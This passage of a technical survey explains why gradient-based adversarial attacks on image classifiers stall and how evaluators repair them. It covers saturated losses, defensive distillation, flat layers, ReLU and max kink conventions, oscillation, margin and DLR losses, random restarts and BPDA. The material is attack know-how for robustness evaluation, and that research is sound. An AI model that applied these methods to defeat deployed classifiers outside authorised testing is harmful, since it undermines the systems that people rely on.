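| 32-bit | 16.6 | 87.3 | 104.0 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 708.4 | 745.1 |

These thresholds apply to a single image's loss. If the software averages the loss over a batch of 128 images, each image's gradient is 128 times smaller, and the wrong-class entry becomes zero at a gap about 5 lower.

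In 32-bit arithmetic, when the gap is between about 17 and 87, the gradient is not zero, but it has lost the part that would lower the correct class's score. Suppose the correct score has slope (3, −1) with respect to two pixels, and the wrong score has slope (1, 1). The full gradient points along (1, 1) − (3, −1) = (−2, 2), so PGD lowers the first pixel and raises the second, which reduces the margin. Without the correct-class entry, the computed gradient points along (1, 1), so PGD raises both pixels. Both scores then rise by the same amount, and the margin does not change. A test for exactly zero input gradients would miss this problem, so it is worth checking the correct-class entry separately at step 2.

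*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also treats the problem as relative error in the gradient, which can mislead an attack before the gradient disappears. It identifies the main causes as rounding and underflow, in which numbers too small to store are lost. Its remedy is to rescale the scores according to the gap between the two highest.

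The ballot networks had score gaps large enough for the wrong-class probability to underflow to zero. Mahmood's team worked through two similar-looking marks by hand. One had scores of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8, and its gradient was exactly zero. Its wrong-class probability should have been about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, which a subnormal number can represent, so the calculation seems to have discarded subnormals. The other mark had a gap of 36.6, and its wrong-class probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ was large enough to leave a nonzero gradient.

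Mahmood and colleagues then compared cross-entropy with a loss based on the difference between the two raw scores, using the version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes. For the residual network trained with ambiguous marks, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rose from 17% at a budget of 4/255 to 64% at 255/255, where the attacker may replace the image entirely. The raw-score attack reduced accuracy to 0% at every budget. The residual network trained only on clear marks kept 100% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack even at 255/255. The raw-score attack failed on every image at 8/255, but it reduced this network's accuracy to 92% at 32/255 and 0% at 255/255. The zero gradients had made the cross-entropy test uninformative, but they did not mean that this network was weak at small budgets.

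Two quick tests can separate rounding from a true plateau. One is to repeat the gradient calculation in 64-bit arithmetic from the first layer onwards. If the zero disappears, the function was not flat. Mahmood's team did not try this, but the gap of 97.8 is far below the size at which 64-bit arithmetic underflows.

The other test is to divide all the scores by a constant. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack, Croce and Hein (2020) point out that this leaves every classification unchanged. It therefore cannot change the model's robustness, but it can greatly change the gradient. They divided a published CIFAR-10 model's scores by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. At the original scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling the scores alone made the robustness estimate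 much more accurate. They measured the share of zero entries, which also detects gradients that have vanished at most pixels but not all.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of a saturated loss began as a defence. Papernot's team proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The method modifies softmax with a temperature T, which divides every score before the exponential:

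pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature T makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains the first network at a high temperature, trains the second at the same temperature on the first network's probabilities, and then uses the second with T set back to 1.

Papernot's team argued that this would make the network less sensitive to its input. Softmax's derivative contains a factor of 1/T, so a higher temperature gives smaller slopes for fixed scores. They expected the weights to preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, although they said the explanation needed further formal analysis. The experiments seemed to support them. Gradients shrank by a factor of about 10³⁰, and their attack's success rate on handwritten digits fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

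The argument assumes fixed scores, but training changes them. To reach the same probabilities at T = 100, the network learns scores about 100 times larger, which cancels the division. Returning to T = 1 removes the division but leaves the large scores, which is why the gradients were tiny. A score gap of 5 in an ordinary network would become a gap of about 500, and the wrong-class probability would fall from 0.7% to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which is zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

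Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke the defence by adapting the attack that Papernot's team had used, which changes a few pixels at a time to reach a chosen wrong class. Their main change was to restore the division of the scores by T before softmax when computing the gradient. On the distilled network, the adapted attack succeeded on 96.4% of images, changing 36 pixels on average, while the original attack had succeeded on 0.45%. On an ordinary network, the adapted attack succeeded on 86% of images and changed 45 pixels. This comparison does not prove that distillation made the network weaker, because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

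Their later attack on the raw scores allowed a fairer comparison because it succeeded on every image for both kinds of network. For a randomly chosen target class, the average L2 change rose with distillation from 1.76 to 2.2 on handwritten digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Distillation may therefore have moved the decision boundary a little, but far too little to explain the original results.

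Earlier attacks had also failed for reasons other than vanishing gradients, and an attack with a nonzero gradient may still follow a poor direction. One version of the few-pixel attack already used the raw scores, so its gradient did not vanish, but it gave equal weight to changes in every score. Raising the score of a very unlikely class from −100 to −90 counted as much as lowering the leading class's score from 10 to 0, and the larger scores of a distilled network made this flaw worse. The fast gradient sign method remained ineffective even after dividing the scores by T, which Carlini and Wagner could not explain.

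### Flat layers

If the gradient is nonzero at the scores, the flat part is earlier in the computation. Some components are flat only for certain inputs, while others are flat everywhere except at isolated thresholds or along thin boundaries. A random starting point may get an attack out of a flat region caused by the first kind of component, but with the second kind it will almost certainly land on another flat spot.

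| Component | Where its slope is zero | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Below zero | In places |
| Clipping | Outside the permitted range | In places |
| Maximum of several values | For every value except the largest | In places |
| Sigmoid | Nowhere in exact arithmetic, but rounding produces zeros at extreme inputs | In places |
| Rounding and quantised activations | Between jumps | Almost everywhere |
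| Spiking threshold | Everywhere except the threshold | Almost everywhere |
| Decision tree | Inside each region with a fixed output | Almost everywhere |
| Nearest-neighbour label | Until examples with another label become closest | Almost everywhere |

(Ties inside a maximum are kinks, which need separate treatment.)

A single inactive ReLU rarely stalls an attack, because it blocks only the paths that run through it. In a layer of three ReLUs with inputs −1, −2 and 0.5, the third is active and passes the gradient back. If its input were −0.5 instead, all three would output zero and the layer would block the gradient. The plateau ends when one of the three inputs rises above zero, so their values also show how far the search has to go.

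The sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which is 0.25 at u = 0 and about 0.00005 at u = 10. In 32-bit arithmetic, σ(u) rounds to exactly 1 at about u = 16.6, so software that uses this slope formula returns zero. For negative u, the computed slope stays above zero until u reaches about −87 or −104. These thresholds are the same as for the loss, because a sigmoid is a two-class softmax. The same 64-bit test can therefore detect a saturated sigmoid.

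Rounding produces zeros that no extra precision will remove. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, a survey of models compressed to run on local hardware, give the usual formula for quantisation, which stores values as small integers:

x_q = clip( round(x/S) + Z, q_min, q_max )

S is the width of one level, and Z is an offset. With S = 0.1 and Z = 0, every x between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 3. The slope is zero inside that interval and undefined at its ends, where the output jumps. Huang's team warn that an attacker can get around the resulting gradient masking by using the full-precision model to make adversarial examples.

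The effect of quantisation on the input gradient depends on what was quantised. Rounding the activations, the values that pass between layers, puts a step function between the input and the output, but rounding only the stored weights does not. The weights are constants during an attack, so a layer that multiplies its input by a rounded weight of 0.3 still has a slope of 0.3. If a model with only its weights quantised has an input gradient of zero, something other than the rounding is the cause.

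A neuron in a spiking network sends a pulse only when its internal voltage reaches a threshold, so its output is a step from 0 to 1 with zero slope on both sides. A decision tree is built from similar steps. Each branch tests whether one input value exceeds a threshold, so the tree divides the inputs into boxes and gives one fixed answer in each. Averaging many trees makes the boxes smaller, but the average is still constant inside every box.

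A nearest-neighbour classifier is flat only at its final step. The distances to the training examples change smoothly as the input moves, but the label depends only on which distance is smallest. An evaluator can see this by testing the gradients of the distances and the label separately, and can then use the distances as a starting point for repairing the attack.

### Distance terms with no slope

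Even when the model has useful gradients, the attack's own objective may not. Some attacks look for an altered image whose output probabilities differ as much as possible from those of the original. They usually measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the vector of probabilities for the original image and q the vector for the altered one, the divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

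The KL divergence KL(p‖q) compares the model's probabilities p on the original image with its probabilities q on the altered image. It is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise, so the original image is a minimum. The gradient of the divergence with respect to the altered image's scores is q − p, which has the same form as the cross-entropy gradient, with p in place of the one-hot label. At the original image, q equals p and every entry of this gradient is zero, so a gradient-based attack that starts there cannot move, however good the model's gradients are.

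Starting with a little random noise solves this because the zero occurs at a single point, not across a region. Suppose the original probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) and the noise changes them to (0.89, 0.11). The gradient is now (−0.01, 0.01), and PGD can take a full step that lowers the first score and raises the second. But if the noise produces (0.91, 0.09), the signs reverse and the attack begins by making the model more confident in the correct class. Several noisy starts are therefore safer than one. Noise is unlikely to help if the loss is saturated, since p and q may both round to (1, 0).

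Terms that measure the size of the change can have the same defect. The L0 norm counts changed pixels, so changing a pixel by 0.2 or by 0.3 adds the same 1. The norm's slope is zero wherever every pixel has already changed, and its value jumps when a pixel's change reaches zero. Gradient descent therefore gets no indication of which changes it could undo.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation:

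Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.01 contributes 0.09 to this sum, a change of 0.1 contributes 0.91, and a change of 1 contributes 0.999. The slopes at these points are about 16.5, 1.65 and 0.002. The term therefore pushes small changes strongly toward zero and has little effect on large ones, which is reasonable when the aim is to alter few pixels, each by any amount. A smaller σ would match the true count more closely but would bring back the flatness.

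The smooth term is not enough on its own. When Cinà's team used it without the rest of their method, the attack changed every pixel value, mostly by tiny amounts. They therefore set changes below a threshold to zero after each step, raising the threshold while the image is misclassified and lowering it otherwise. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist sparse changes, the full attack altered a median of 32 of the 3,072 pixel values, compared with 52 for a fast competing attack. A slower competitor, which starts from an image the model already misclassifies, altered 34 but took about twelve times as long.

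The L∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient is zero with respect to all the others. If two pixels have changed by 0.5 and 0.499, the norm term reduces only the first change, while the loss term that encourages misclassification may push the second above it. At the next step, the norm term reduces only the second. Carlini and Wagner found that the search oscillated between such points, so they replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a gradually falling limit.

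### A plateau that helps the attack

The Carlini-Wagner attack contains a flat region by design. Its penalty, max(m(x + δ), 0), is zero for every misclassified image, so only the squared distance contributes a gradient. Each step of plain gradient descent then multiplies the change δ by (1 − 2η). The same shrinking occurs when a search stalls while the image is still correctly classified, but here it is useful because it moves an adversarial example closer to the original image.

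On the earlier model, whose margin is 1 − 100x, a search from x = 0 can start with a change of 0.02, which the model misclassifies. With η = 0.1, the change shrinks to 0.016, 0.0128, 0.0102 and then 0.0082. The boundary is at 0.01, so the last step crosses back to the correct side. The penalty becomes active again, and with c = 0.001, the next step raises the change to about 0.0166. The search continues to cross the boundary, and the attacker keeps the smallest change that worked, so far 0.0102.

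An attacker can also delay the start of the plateau. Carlini and Wagner do this with a setting κ, which changes the penalty to max(m(x + δ), −κ) so that it becomes flat only when a wrong class leads by κ. The attack then makes larger changes to the input, but the model's mistakes are more confident and the altered inputs are more likely to fool other models.

The σ-zero attack uses the same plateau without the constant c. Cinà and colleagues add 1 to the penalty while the model still classifies the image correctly, and they divide their approximate pixel count by the number of pixel values so that the count stays between 0 and 1. Any misclassified image therefore has a lower total than any correctly classified one. The extra 1 is flat on both sides of the boundary, and they set its gradient to zero, which does not affect their results. A count of zero gradients should leave out images that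 the model already misclassifies, because a zero gradient from either attack's penalty on those images means that the attack has succeeded.

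## Choosing a derivative where the function has a kink

Some zero gradients come from kinks, where the software returns zero only by convention. Choosing another value there can let a stalled attack continue without changing the model, but this isn't an option on a plateau, where zero is the only correct derivative.

### The slopes that a kink allows

The Clarke subdifferential is the set of slopes that can stand in for a derivative at a kink. To find it, approach the kink through points where the function has an ordinary gradient and note every value those gradients approach. The set contains these limits and all weighted averages of them. Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, gives the formal definition, which for a function F with a single output is

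∂F(x) = conv { lim ∇F(xₖ) : xₖ → x, with F differentiable at every xₖ }

where "conv" adds the weighted averages. If the function is smooth around x, the set contains only the ordinary gradient.

The slope of ReLU approaches 0 from the left of zero and 1 from the right, and the weighted averages of these two limits fill the interval [0, 1]. The maximum of two values a and b has gradient (1, 0) where a is larger and (0, 1) where b is larger. At a tie, the weighted averages of these gradients are the vectors (t, 1 − t) for every t from 0 to 1. If four values tie, the averages include every way of dividing a total slope of 1 into nonnegative shares among them.

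Now consider a model with one input and the margin

m(x) = min(0.5, 0.5 − x)

The margin is 0.5 for every negative x, then falls to 0 at the decision boundary, x = 0.5. At x = −0.01, every nearby point has slope 0, so the set of possible derivatives contains only 0 and no convention for choosing from it can help the attack. At x = 0, the set is [−1, 0]. The attack stalls there if the software returns 0. Any negative number in the set, such as −1, would move it towards the boundary, and PGD would take the same step for all of them because it uses only the derivative's sign.

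### What software returns

*Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021) points out that PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, three widely used libraries for training neural networks, all use 0 as the derivative of ReLU at zero. For a maximum, the derivative used at a tie can vary within one library. The table shows what PyTorch returns when two values tie.

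| Operation | Gradient at the tie |
|---|---|
| torch.amax, or torch.max over all values | (0.5, 0.5) |
| torch.maximum of two values | (0.5, 0.5) |
| torch.max along one axis | All to the position it reports |
| Python's built-in max | (1, 0) |
| Max-pooling | All to one value |

The first and third rows come from the documentation for PyTorch's *torch.amax*, and the others come from three threads on the PyTorch forum: *Gradient of `maximum` and `minimum` functions*, *Difference between SelectBackward and MaxBackward1* and *Different behaviour when min/max reduce over all vs dim*. According to Boustany, max-pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each small patch, normally sends the gradient to the first tied value.

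The equal shares follow from a general rule in PyTorch's documentation. For a convex operation, such as ReLU or a maximum, the library should return the shortest subgradient because it gives the direction of steepest descent. For ReLU at zero, the shortest element of [0, 1] is 0. For a maximum of two tied inputs, the shortest vector of the form (t, 1 − t) is (0.5, 0.5). For a concave operation, such as a minimum, the library should also return the shortest vector, which gives the direction of steepest ascent.

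Setting ReLU's slope to 0 at an input of zero can mislead an attacker who wants to raise its output. The attacker could raise it by increasing the input, but a slope of 0 hides this. The same slope is correct for an attacker who wants to lower the output, because no small step from zero can lower it.

The library also applies its conventions to each operation separately, so two programs that compute the same margin can return different slopes. Here are four ways to compute min(0.5, 0.5 − x), with the slope each gives at x = 0.

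| Program | Slope at x = 0 | Does the attack move? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 − ReLU(x) | 0 | No |
| torch.minimum(0.5, 0.5 − x) | −0.5 | Yes |
| Python's min(0.5, 0.5 − x) | 0 | No |
| Python's min(0.5 − x, 0.5) | −1 | Yes |

The last two differ only in the order of the arguments, because Python keeps the first of two equal values.

Combining operations can even produce a slope outside the Clarke subdifferential. Boustany's example, 2·ReLU(x) − ⅓·ReLU(−x), has slope ⅓ to the left of zero and 2 to the right, so its subdifferential at zero is [⅓, 2]. But with the usual convention both ReLUs contribute 0 there, so the software returns 0. An attack trying to increase this function would stall at zero, although any valid subgradient would have moved it.

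An evaluator can test for this without rewriting the library. Bertoin and colleagues replace ReLU(x) with

ReLU(x) + s · ( ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + x )

The part in brackets is always zero, so the model's outputs stay the same, but the computed slope at zero becomes s. If the input gradient is zero with s = 0 and nonzero with s = 1, a kink caused the zero gradient. The original model also misclassifies any adversarial example found with s = 1, since both versions compute the same function.

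### How often rounding lands on a kink

In exact arithmetic, a point chosen at random has zero probability of lying on a kink. Rounding widens kinks because it makes nearly equal values equal. In 32-bit arithmetic, 0.5 − x rounds to 0.5 for every x between 0 and about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, so torch.minimum treats that whole interval as a tie. In 16-bit arithmetic, the interval extends to about 0.00012.

Bertoin and colleagues saw the effect when they trained two copies of a network on handwritten digits. The copies started with the same weights and received the same training images in the same order, but one used a slope of 0 for ReLU at zero and the other used 1. Their weights remained identical until iteration 65, when the input to one ReLU was exactly zero, and then diverged. The weights did not diverge when the copies were trained in 64-bit arithmetic.

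The team then drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers and checked whether the choice of slope changed the gradient on any batch of digits. Boustany ran a similar test of max-pooling on a larger network, VGG11, using CIFAR-10. When values tied for the maximum, he compared sending the gradient to one of them with splitting it equally among them. He used a threshold to exclude differences that rounding error could explain.

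| Precision | ReLU: sets of weights affected | ReLU: batches affected | Max-pooling: sets of weights affected | Max-pooling: batches affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 100% | 0.05% | 100% | 100% |
| 32-bit | 40% | 0.0002% | 100% | 46.67% |
| 64-bit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A set of weights counts as affected if even one batch is affected, so the same experiment can produce both 40% and 0.0002%. When the choice did matter for ReLU in 32-bit arithmetic, the median difference between the two gradients was 25 times the length of the gradient computed with a slope of 0. In a later version of the paper, Bertoin and colleagues put the affected share of weight space at about 10% to 90% in 32-bit arithmetic. That share tended to grow with the size of the network and the number of training images.

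The max-pooling figures come from a different network and dataset, so they do not show that ties are more common than zeros at a ReLU. But ties can also arise without rounding, because, as Boustany notes, images often contain patches of identical pixels, such as the background of a handwritten digit. A tie can slow an attack that needs to lower the maximum. If four values are all 1 and the gradient goes to only one of them, a step lowers that value and leaves the maximum at 1. The attack needs four steps to lower all four, whereas splitting the gradient equally would lower them together.

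The choice of slope at the kink now seems to affect training less than the first experiments suggested. Bertoin's team originally found that slopes more than about 0.1 from zero reduced VGG11's test accuracy on CIFAR-10, unless the network used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside it. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they reported from two runs that using a slope of 0 instead of 1 gave a gain of more than 10 percentage points. Boustany reports that the team published an erratum in 2023 saying the effect was considerably weaker than first stated.

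In *[Re] Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Martorella, Ramirez Contreras and Garcia (2023) repeated some of the original experiments. In 32-bit arithmetic, the training loss and error fluctuated but seemed to stay around the same average, according to the slides by Martorella and Ramírez. In 16-bit arithmetic, the choice of slope at zero shifted both.

Boustany found that when values tie in max-pooling, test accuracy is similar whether one of them receives the whole gradient or all of them share it equally. Training became unstable only with gradients far outside the Clarke subdifferential, produced by a setting at least 1,000 times the one that gives equal shares. He recommends equal shares because they give the gradient with the smallest norm.

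These experiments concern training, and their main results include no adversarial attacks. They also compare gradients with respect to the weights, while an attack needs gradients with respect to the pixels. They therefore don't measure how often a convention makes a model look robust. The risk may be greater than one would expect from random weights, because attacks often start from special points. For example, if the first layer has no bias terms, an all-black image gives every ReLU in that layer an input of exactly zero. With the usual convention, the whole input gradient is zero.

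### Jumping back and forth across a kink

An attack can also keep moving near a kink without getting anywhere. Grindstaff, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks*, illustrate this with gradient descent on

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 2|x₂|

The minimum is at (0, 0). The slope in x₁ is 2x₁, which shrinks as x₁ approaches zero. The slope in x₂ stays at 2 or −2 however close x₂ gets to zero. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies x₁ by 0.8 and moves x₂ by 0.2. Starting from (1, 0.1), the search proceeds as follows.

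| Step | x₁ | x₂ | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.1 | 0.212 |
| 50 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.200 |

The first coordinate converges, but the second jumps between 0.1 and −0.1 forever, so f never falls below 0.2. A test for zero gradients would not detect this, because the slope in x₂ always has size 2. Comparing the directions of successive steps is more informative, because each step reverses the one before it once x₁ has settled.

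The same function can be written as the maximum of x₁² + 2x₂ and x₁² − 2x₂. Grindstaff and colleagues argue that any attack that minimises a maximum risks oscillating. The gradient depends only on the largest value, so a step that lowers it may raise a slightly smaller one, which then becomes the largest at the next step. Such near-ties are likely when there are thousands of values.

### Penalising every large change

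The same kind of oscillation led Carlini and Wagner to replace the L∞ norm with a penalty on every change above a falling threshold τ. Their objective is:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

Carlini and Wagner printed the penalty without the absolute value, which it needs to limit negative changes too. In the earlier example of two pixels changed by 0.5 and 0.499, a threshold of 0.45 gives the penalty a slope of 1 for both, so the attack reduces both changes together. A third pixel changed by 0.1 can change further without penalty until its total change reaches the threshold.

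The attack lowers the threshold in rounds:

1. Set τ to 1 and c to a very small number.
2. Minimise the objective. If this produces no adversarial example, double c and try again, giving up if c exceeds a fixed limit.
3. If every change is now smaller than τ, multiply τ by 0.9 and return to step 2, starting from the latest solution.
4. Otherwise, stop.

After 10 successful rounds τ is about 0.35, and after 33 it is below 8/255, a common budget for CIFAR-10. The penalty still has a kink wherever a change equals τ, so individual pixels can oscillate around the threshold. But the attack no longer leaves one large change unpenalized while it reduces another.

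For randomly chosen target classes, this attack succeeded on every image, and the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.16 on handwritten digits and 0.013 on CIFAR-10. An iterative version of the fast gradient sign method also succeeded every time, with averages of 0.19 and 0.014. That method clips the changes to a limit, as PGD does, and searches for the smallest limit that works, so it never differentiates the norm. The threshold therefore made the attack work, but the attack did only modestly better than a method that avoids the kink.

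The threshold attack can also take a lot of computation. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) tried 8 values of c and 30 fixed values of τ on handwritten digits, with 2,000 iterations for each combination. That is up to 480,000 iterations per image, so the experiments covered only 100 test images. The attack library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) uses a simpler version, with a change of variables that keeps every pixel within the budget, so it needs no threshold. Grindstaff and colleagues adapted the threshold to tropical distance, which also depends on a largest and a smallest coordinate.

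### Comparing the remedies

Other remedies suit different problems, and some that reduce oscillation do nothing for an attack stuck at a zero gradient.

| Remedy | Zero returned at a kink | Plateau | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another subgradient | Can free the attack | No help | Little help |
| Smaller steps | No help | No help | Makes it narrower |
| Averaging nearby slopes | Usually frees the attack | Helps near an edge | Reduces it |
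| Smoothing the maximum | Usually frees the attack | Helps near an edge | Reduces it |
| Random starts | Often free the attack | Help if a start lands past the edge | Little help |

Taking smaller steps is the simplest way to reduce oscillation, but it slows the rest of the search. In the example above, a step size of 0.01 moves x₂ by only 0.02 at a time, so it ends up within 0.02 of zero. But x₁ then needs 114 steps to shrink to a tenth of its value, compared with 11 at the original step size. Starting with large steps and gradually reducing them avoids much of this slowdown.

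Averaging replaces the slope at one point with the mean slope at random points around it. Suppose the attack samples x₂ uniformly within 0.2 of its current value. At x₂ = 0.1, three quarters of the samples have slope 2 and the rest have slope −2, so the average is 1. A step of size 0.1 then moves x₂ to zero, where the average slope is also zero. With a limited number of samples, the average is approximate, and each sample requires another gradient computation.

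For the margin min(0.5, 0.5 − x), averaging the slope over points within 0.1 of x = 0 gives −0.5. The average is also nonzero a short way into the plateau. At x = −0.05, a quarter of the samples lie beyond the edge, so the average is −0.25. At x = −0.2, none do, so the average is zero and the attack stalls. Averaging can also fail at a symmetrical kink. If an attack tries to increase |x| from x = 0, the slopes −1 and 1 cancel, even though moving in either direction would increase |x|.

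A smooth maximum gives part of the gradient to every value that is close to the largest. The usual formula is

(1/β) · log Σ exp(βzᵢ)

The gradient for each value is its softmax weight, computed after multiplying all the values by β. With β = 1,000, values of 0.5 and 0.499 receive weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, whereas the exact maximum gives them 1 and 0. A smaller β spreads the gradient more evenly but makes the approximation worse. With n values, the formula can exceed the true maximum by up to log(n)/β. For the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image and β = 100, this error can reach 0.08, more than twice the budget of 8/255. An attack can avoid the error by computing the exact maximum in the forward pass and using the softmax weights as a surrogate gradient in the backward pass.

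Carlini and Wagner tested whether smoothing a kink helps an attack, though not for a maximum over many pixels. They compared the penalty max(u, 0), where u is how far the target class's score falls below the highest other score, with a smooth version, log(1 + eᵘ) − log 2. On handwritten digits, attacks using either penalty succeeded on every image, with average L2 changes of 3.47 for the original penalty and 3.53 for the smooth one. Smoothing this kink therefore didn't help. The attack had a useful slope for most of the search and reached the kink only at the decision boundary.

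They also compared ways of keeping pixels between 0 and 1. With the same penalty, max(u, 0), clipping inside the objective gave an average change of 4.11, compared with 3.47 for the smooth tanh formula. Clipping each pixel after the step, outside the objective, did slightly better than tanh, at 3.41. Here too, taking the clipping out of the gradient calculation worked about as well as replacing it with a smooth function.

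Random starts help when the original image lies on a kink. For the margin min(0.5, 0.5 − x) at x = 0, half of the nearby starting points are on the falling side, so the chance that ten random starts all miss that side is about 1 in 1,000. Random starts help less against oscillation. If the search starts from x₂ = 0.07 instead of 0.1, the second coordinate still jumps back and forth, now between 0.07 and −0.13. Random starts change only where the search begins, so an evaluator can combine them with any of the other remedies.

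## Replacing the flat part so that the attack can move

An evaluator who has found the flat part of a computation can give the attack another way to choose its direction. The table lists the main repairs roughly from least to most effort, and it makes sense to try them in that order. With every repair, an altered image counts as an adversarial example only if the original model misclassifies it.

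| Repair | What it assumes | How it fails | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the loss | The scores still vary with the input | A layer before the scores is flat | Almost none |
| Restart from random points | Some nearby points have a useful slope | The function is flat almost everywhere | One full attack per restart |
| Use a surrogate gradient | A smooth function behaves roughly like the flat part | The surrogate points the wrong way | More iterations |
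| Attack a smooth copy | The copy makes similar mistakes | The two decision boundaries differ | Building or training the copy |
| Average over nearby points | The plateaus are narrower than the sampling distance | The plateaus are wider | Up to thousands of evaluations per step |

### A loss that does not saturate

If the loss is flat but the scores are not, the attack can use the margin as its loss instead of cross-entropy, or divide the scores by a constant. Either change takes one line of code and adds no meaningful computation. But a constant that suits an image with a score gap of 500 is too large for one with a gap of 5, so Yu and colleagues use each image's own gap.

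AutoAttack uses a loss that needs no divisor. Croce and Hein call it the difference of logits ratio (DLR), "logits" being another name for the raw scores:

DLR(x) = −( z_y − max zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ), with the maximum taken over all i ≠ y

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores, so the loss is the negative margin divided by the spread of the top three scores. If the scores are (10, 6, 2) and the first class is correct, the loss is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −400/800, which is still −0.5. This scaling makes the loss 100 times less sensitive to each score and each score 100 times more sensitive to the pixels, so the input gradient stays the same, whereas the cross-entropy gradient would round to zero.

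Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 published models. The most effective ordinary version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy, 50.4% with the margin and 50.5% with DLR. With Auto-PGD, their version that sets its step sizes automatically, the averages were 54.0%, 49.5% and 48.5%. Replacing cross-entropy therefore lowered average accuracy more than switching to Auto-PGD did. The margin and DLR were close on average, but on individual models the margin left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

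DLR needs at least three classes, so it would not work on the two-class ballot models. It can also create a plateau where the plain margin has a slope. If a model gave all the wrong classes the same score everywhere, the ratio would be −1 for every correctly classified input.

Rescaling can also be much less effective than using a loss that follows the model's decision rule. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked a defence that assigns each class a fixed target vector and chooses the class whose vector is closest to the image's features. Its scores are negative distances, typically near 0 for the chosen class and near −200 for the others. Dividing the scores by a large constant lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 24% to 18%. Minimising the squared distance to each wrong class's vector lowered it to below 0.5%.

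Another defence combined many two-way classifiers and passed their outputs through a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and a second logarithm. Its designers reported almost 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, enough to turn every image the same grey. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and attacked the margin. At a budget of 0.031, accuracy fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class separately, with five random starts for each, reduced accuracy to below 5%.

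An attack can go wrong even when its loss has large gradients. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes "imbalanced gradients", where the gradient of one loss term dominates and pushes the attack towards a poor solution. The margin has two terms, the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes. The proposed remedy, a margin decomposition attack, splits them so that the steeper one does not determine the attack's direction alone.

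### Random restarts

Restarting from random points requires no knowledge of the model, but each restart takes as much computation as the original attack, so it may be better to adjust other settings first. Tramèr's team tested an ensemble with a reported accuracy of 48% at a budget of 0.01. Tripling PGD's step size reduced this to 26%, and running 250 iterations reduced it to 10%. Attacking each image three times lowered accuracy by only three more points. An attack that starts from a misclassified image and works back toward the original then reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating that attack reduced it to 0%.

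### A different derivative in the backward pass

No choice of loss helps when a layer before the scores is flat. Athalye and colleagues introduced a repair for this case called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For a model that rounds its input, it works as follows:

1. Run the image through the real model, including the rounding.
2. Compute derivatives backwards from the loss as usual until reaching the rounding step.
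3. Use the derivative of a smooth stand-in there. Rounding leaves each value almost unchanged, so the stand-in can be the identity function, whose derivative is 1.
4. Continue back to the pixels and take an attack step.
5. Run the new image through the real model and repeat.

Suppose a model rounds its single input x to the nearest 0.1, giving r, and has a margin of 0.2 − r². The margin's true slope with respect to x is zero almost everywhere. BPDA instead uses −2r, the margin's slope with respect to r. Starting from x = 0.3 with a step size of 0.04, PGD then succeeds in four steps.

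| Step | x | r | Margin | Slope used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.11 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.3 | 0.11 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.4 | 0.04 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.04 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.5 | −0.05 | None needed |

Two of the four steps leave the margin unchanged, but the attack has to continue through them. Such steps can cause an optimiser that tracks its progress to adjust wrongly. Auto-PGD, for example, halves its step size at a checkpoint unless at least three quarters of the recent steps have improved the loss. Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack because its gradients are only approximate.

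The stand-in's derivative must at least have the right sign. If the model also inverted the brightness, replacing x with 1 − x before rounding, the identity would move every pixel in the wrong direction. A stand-in with a derivative of −1 would fix this. BPDA is also useful for layers that already have a derivative, if the stand-in's derivative guides the attack better than the layer's own.

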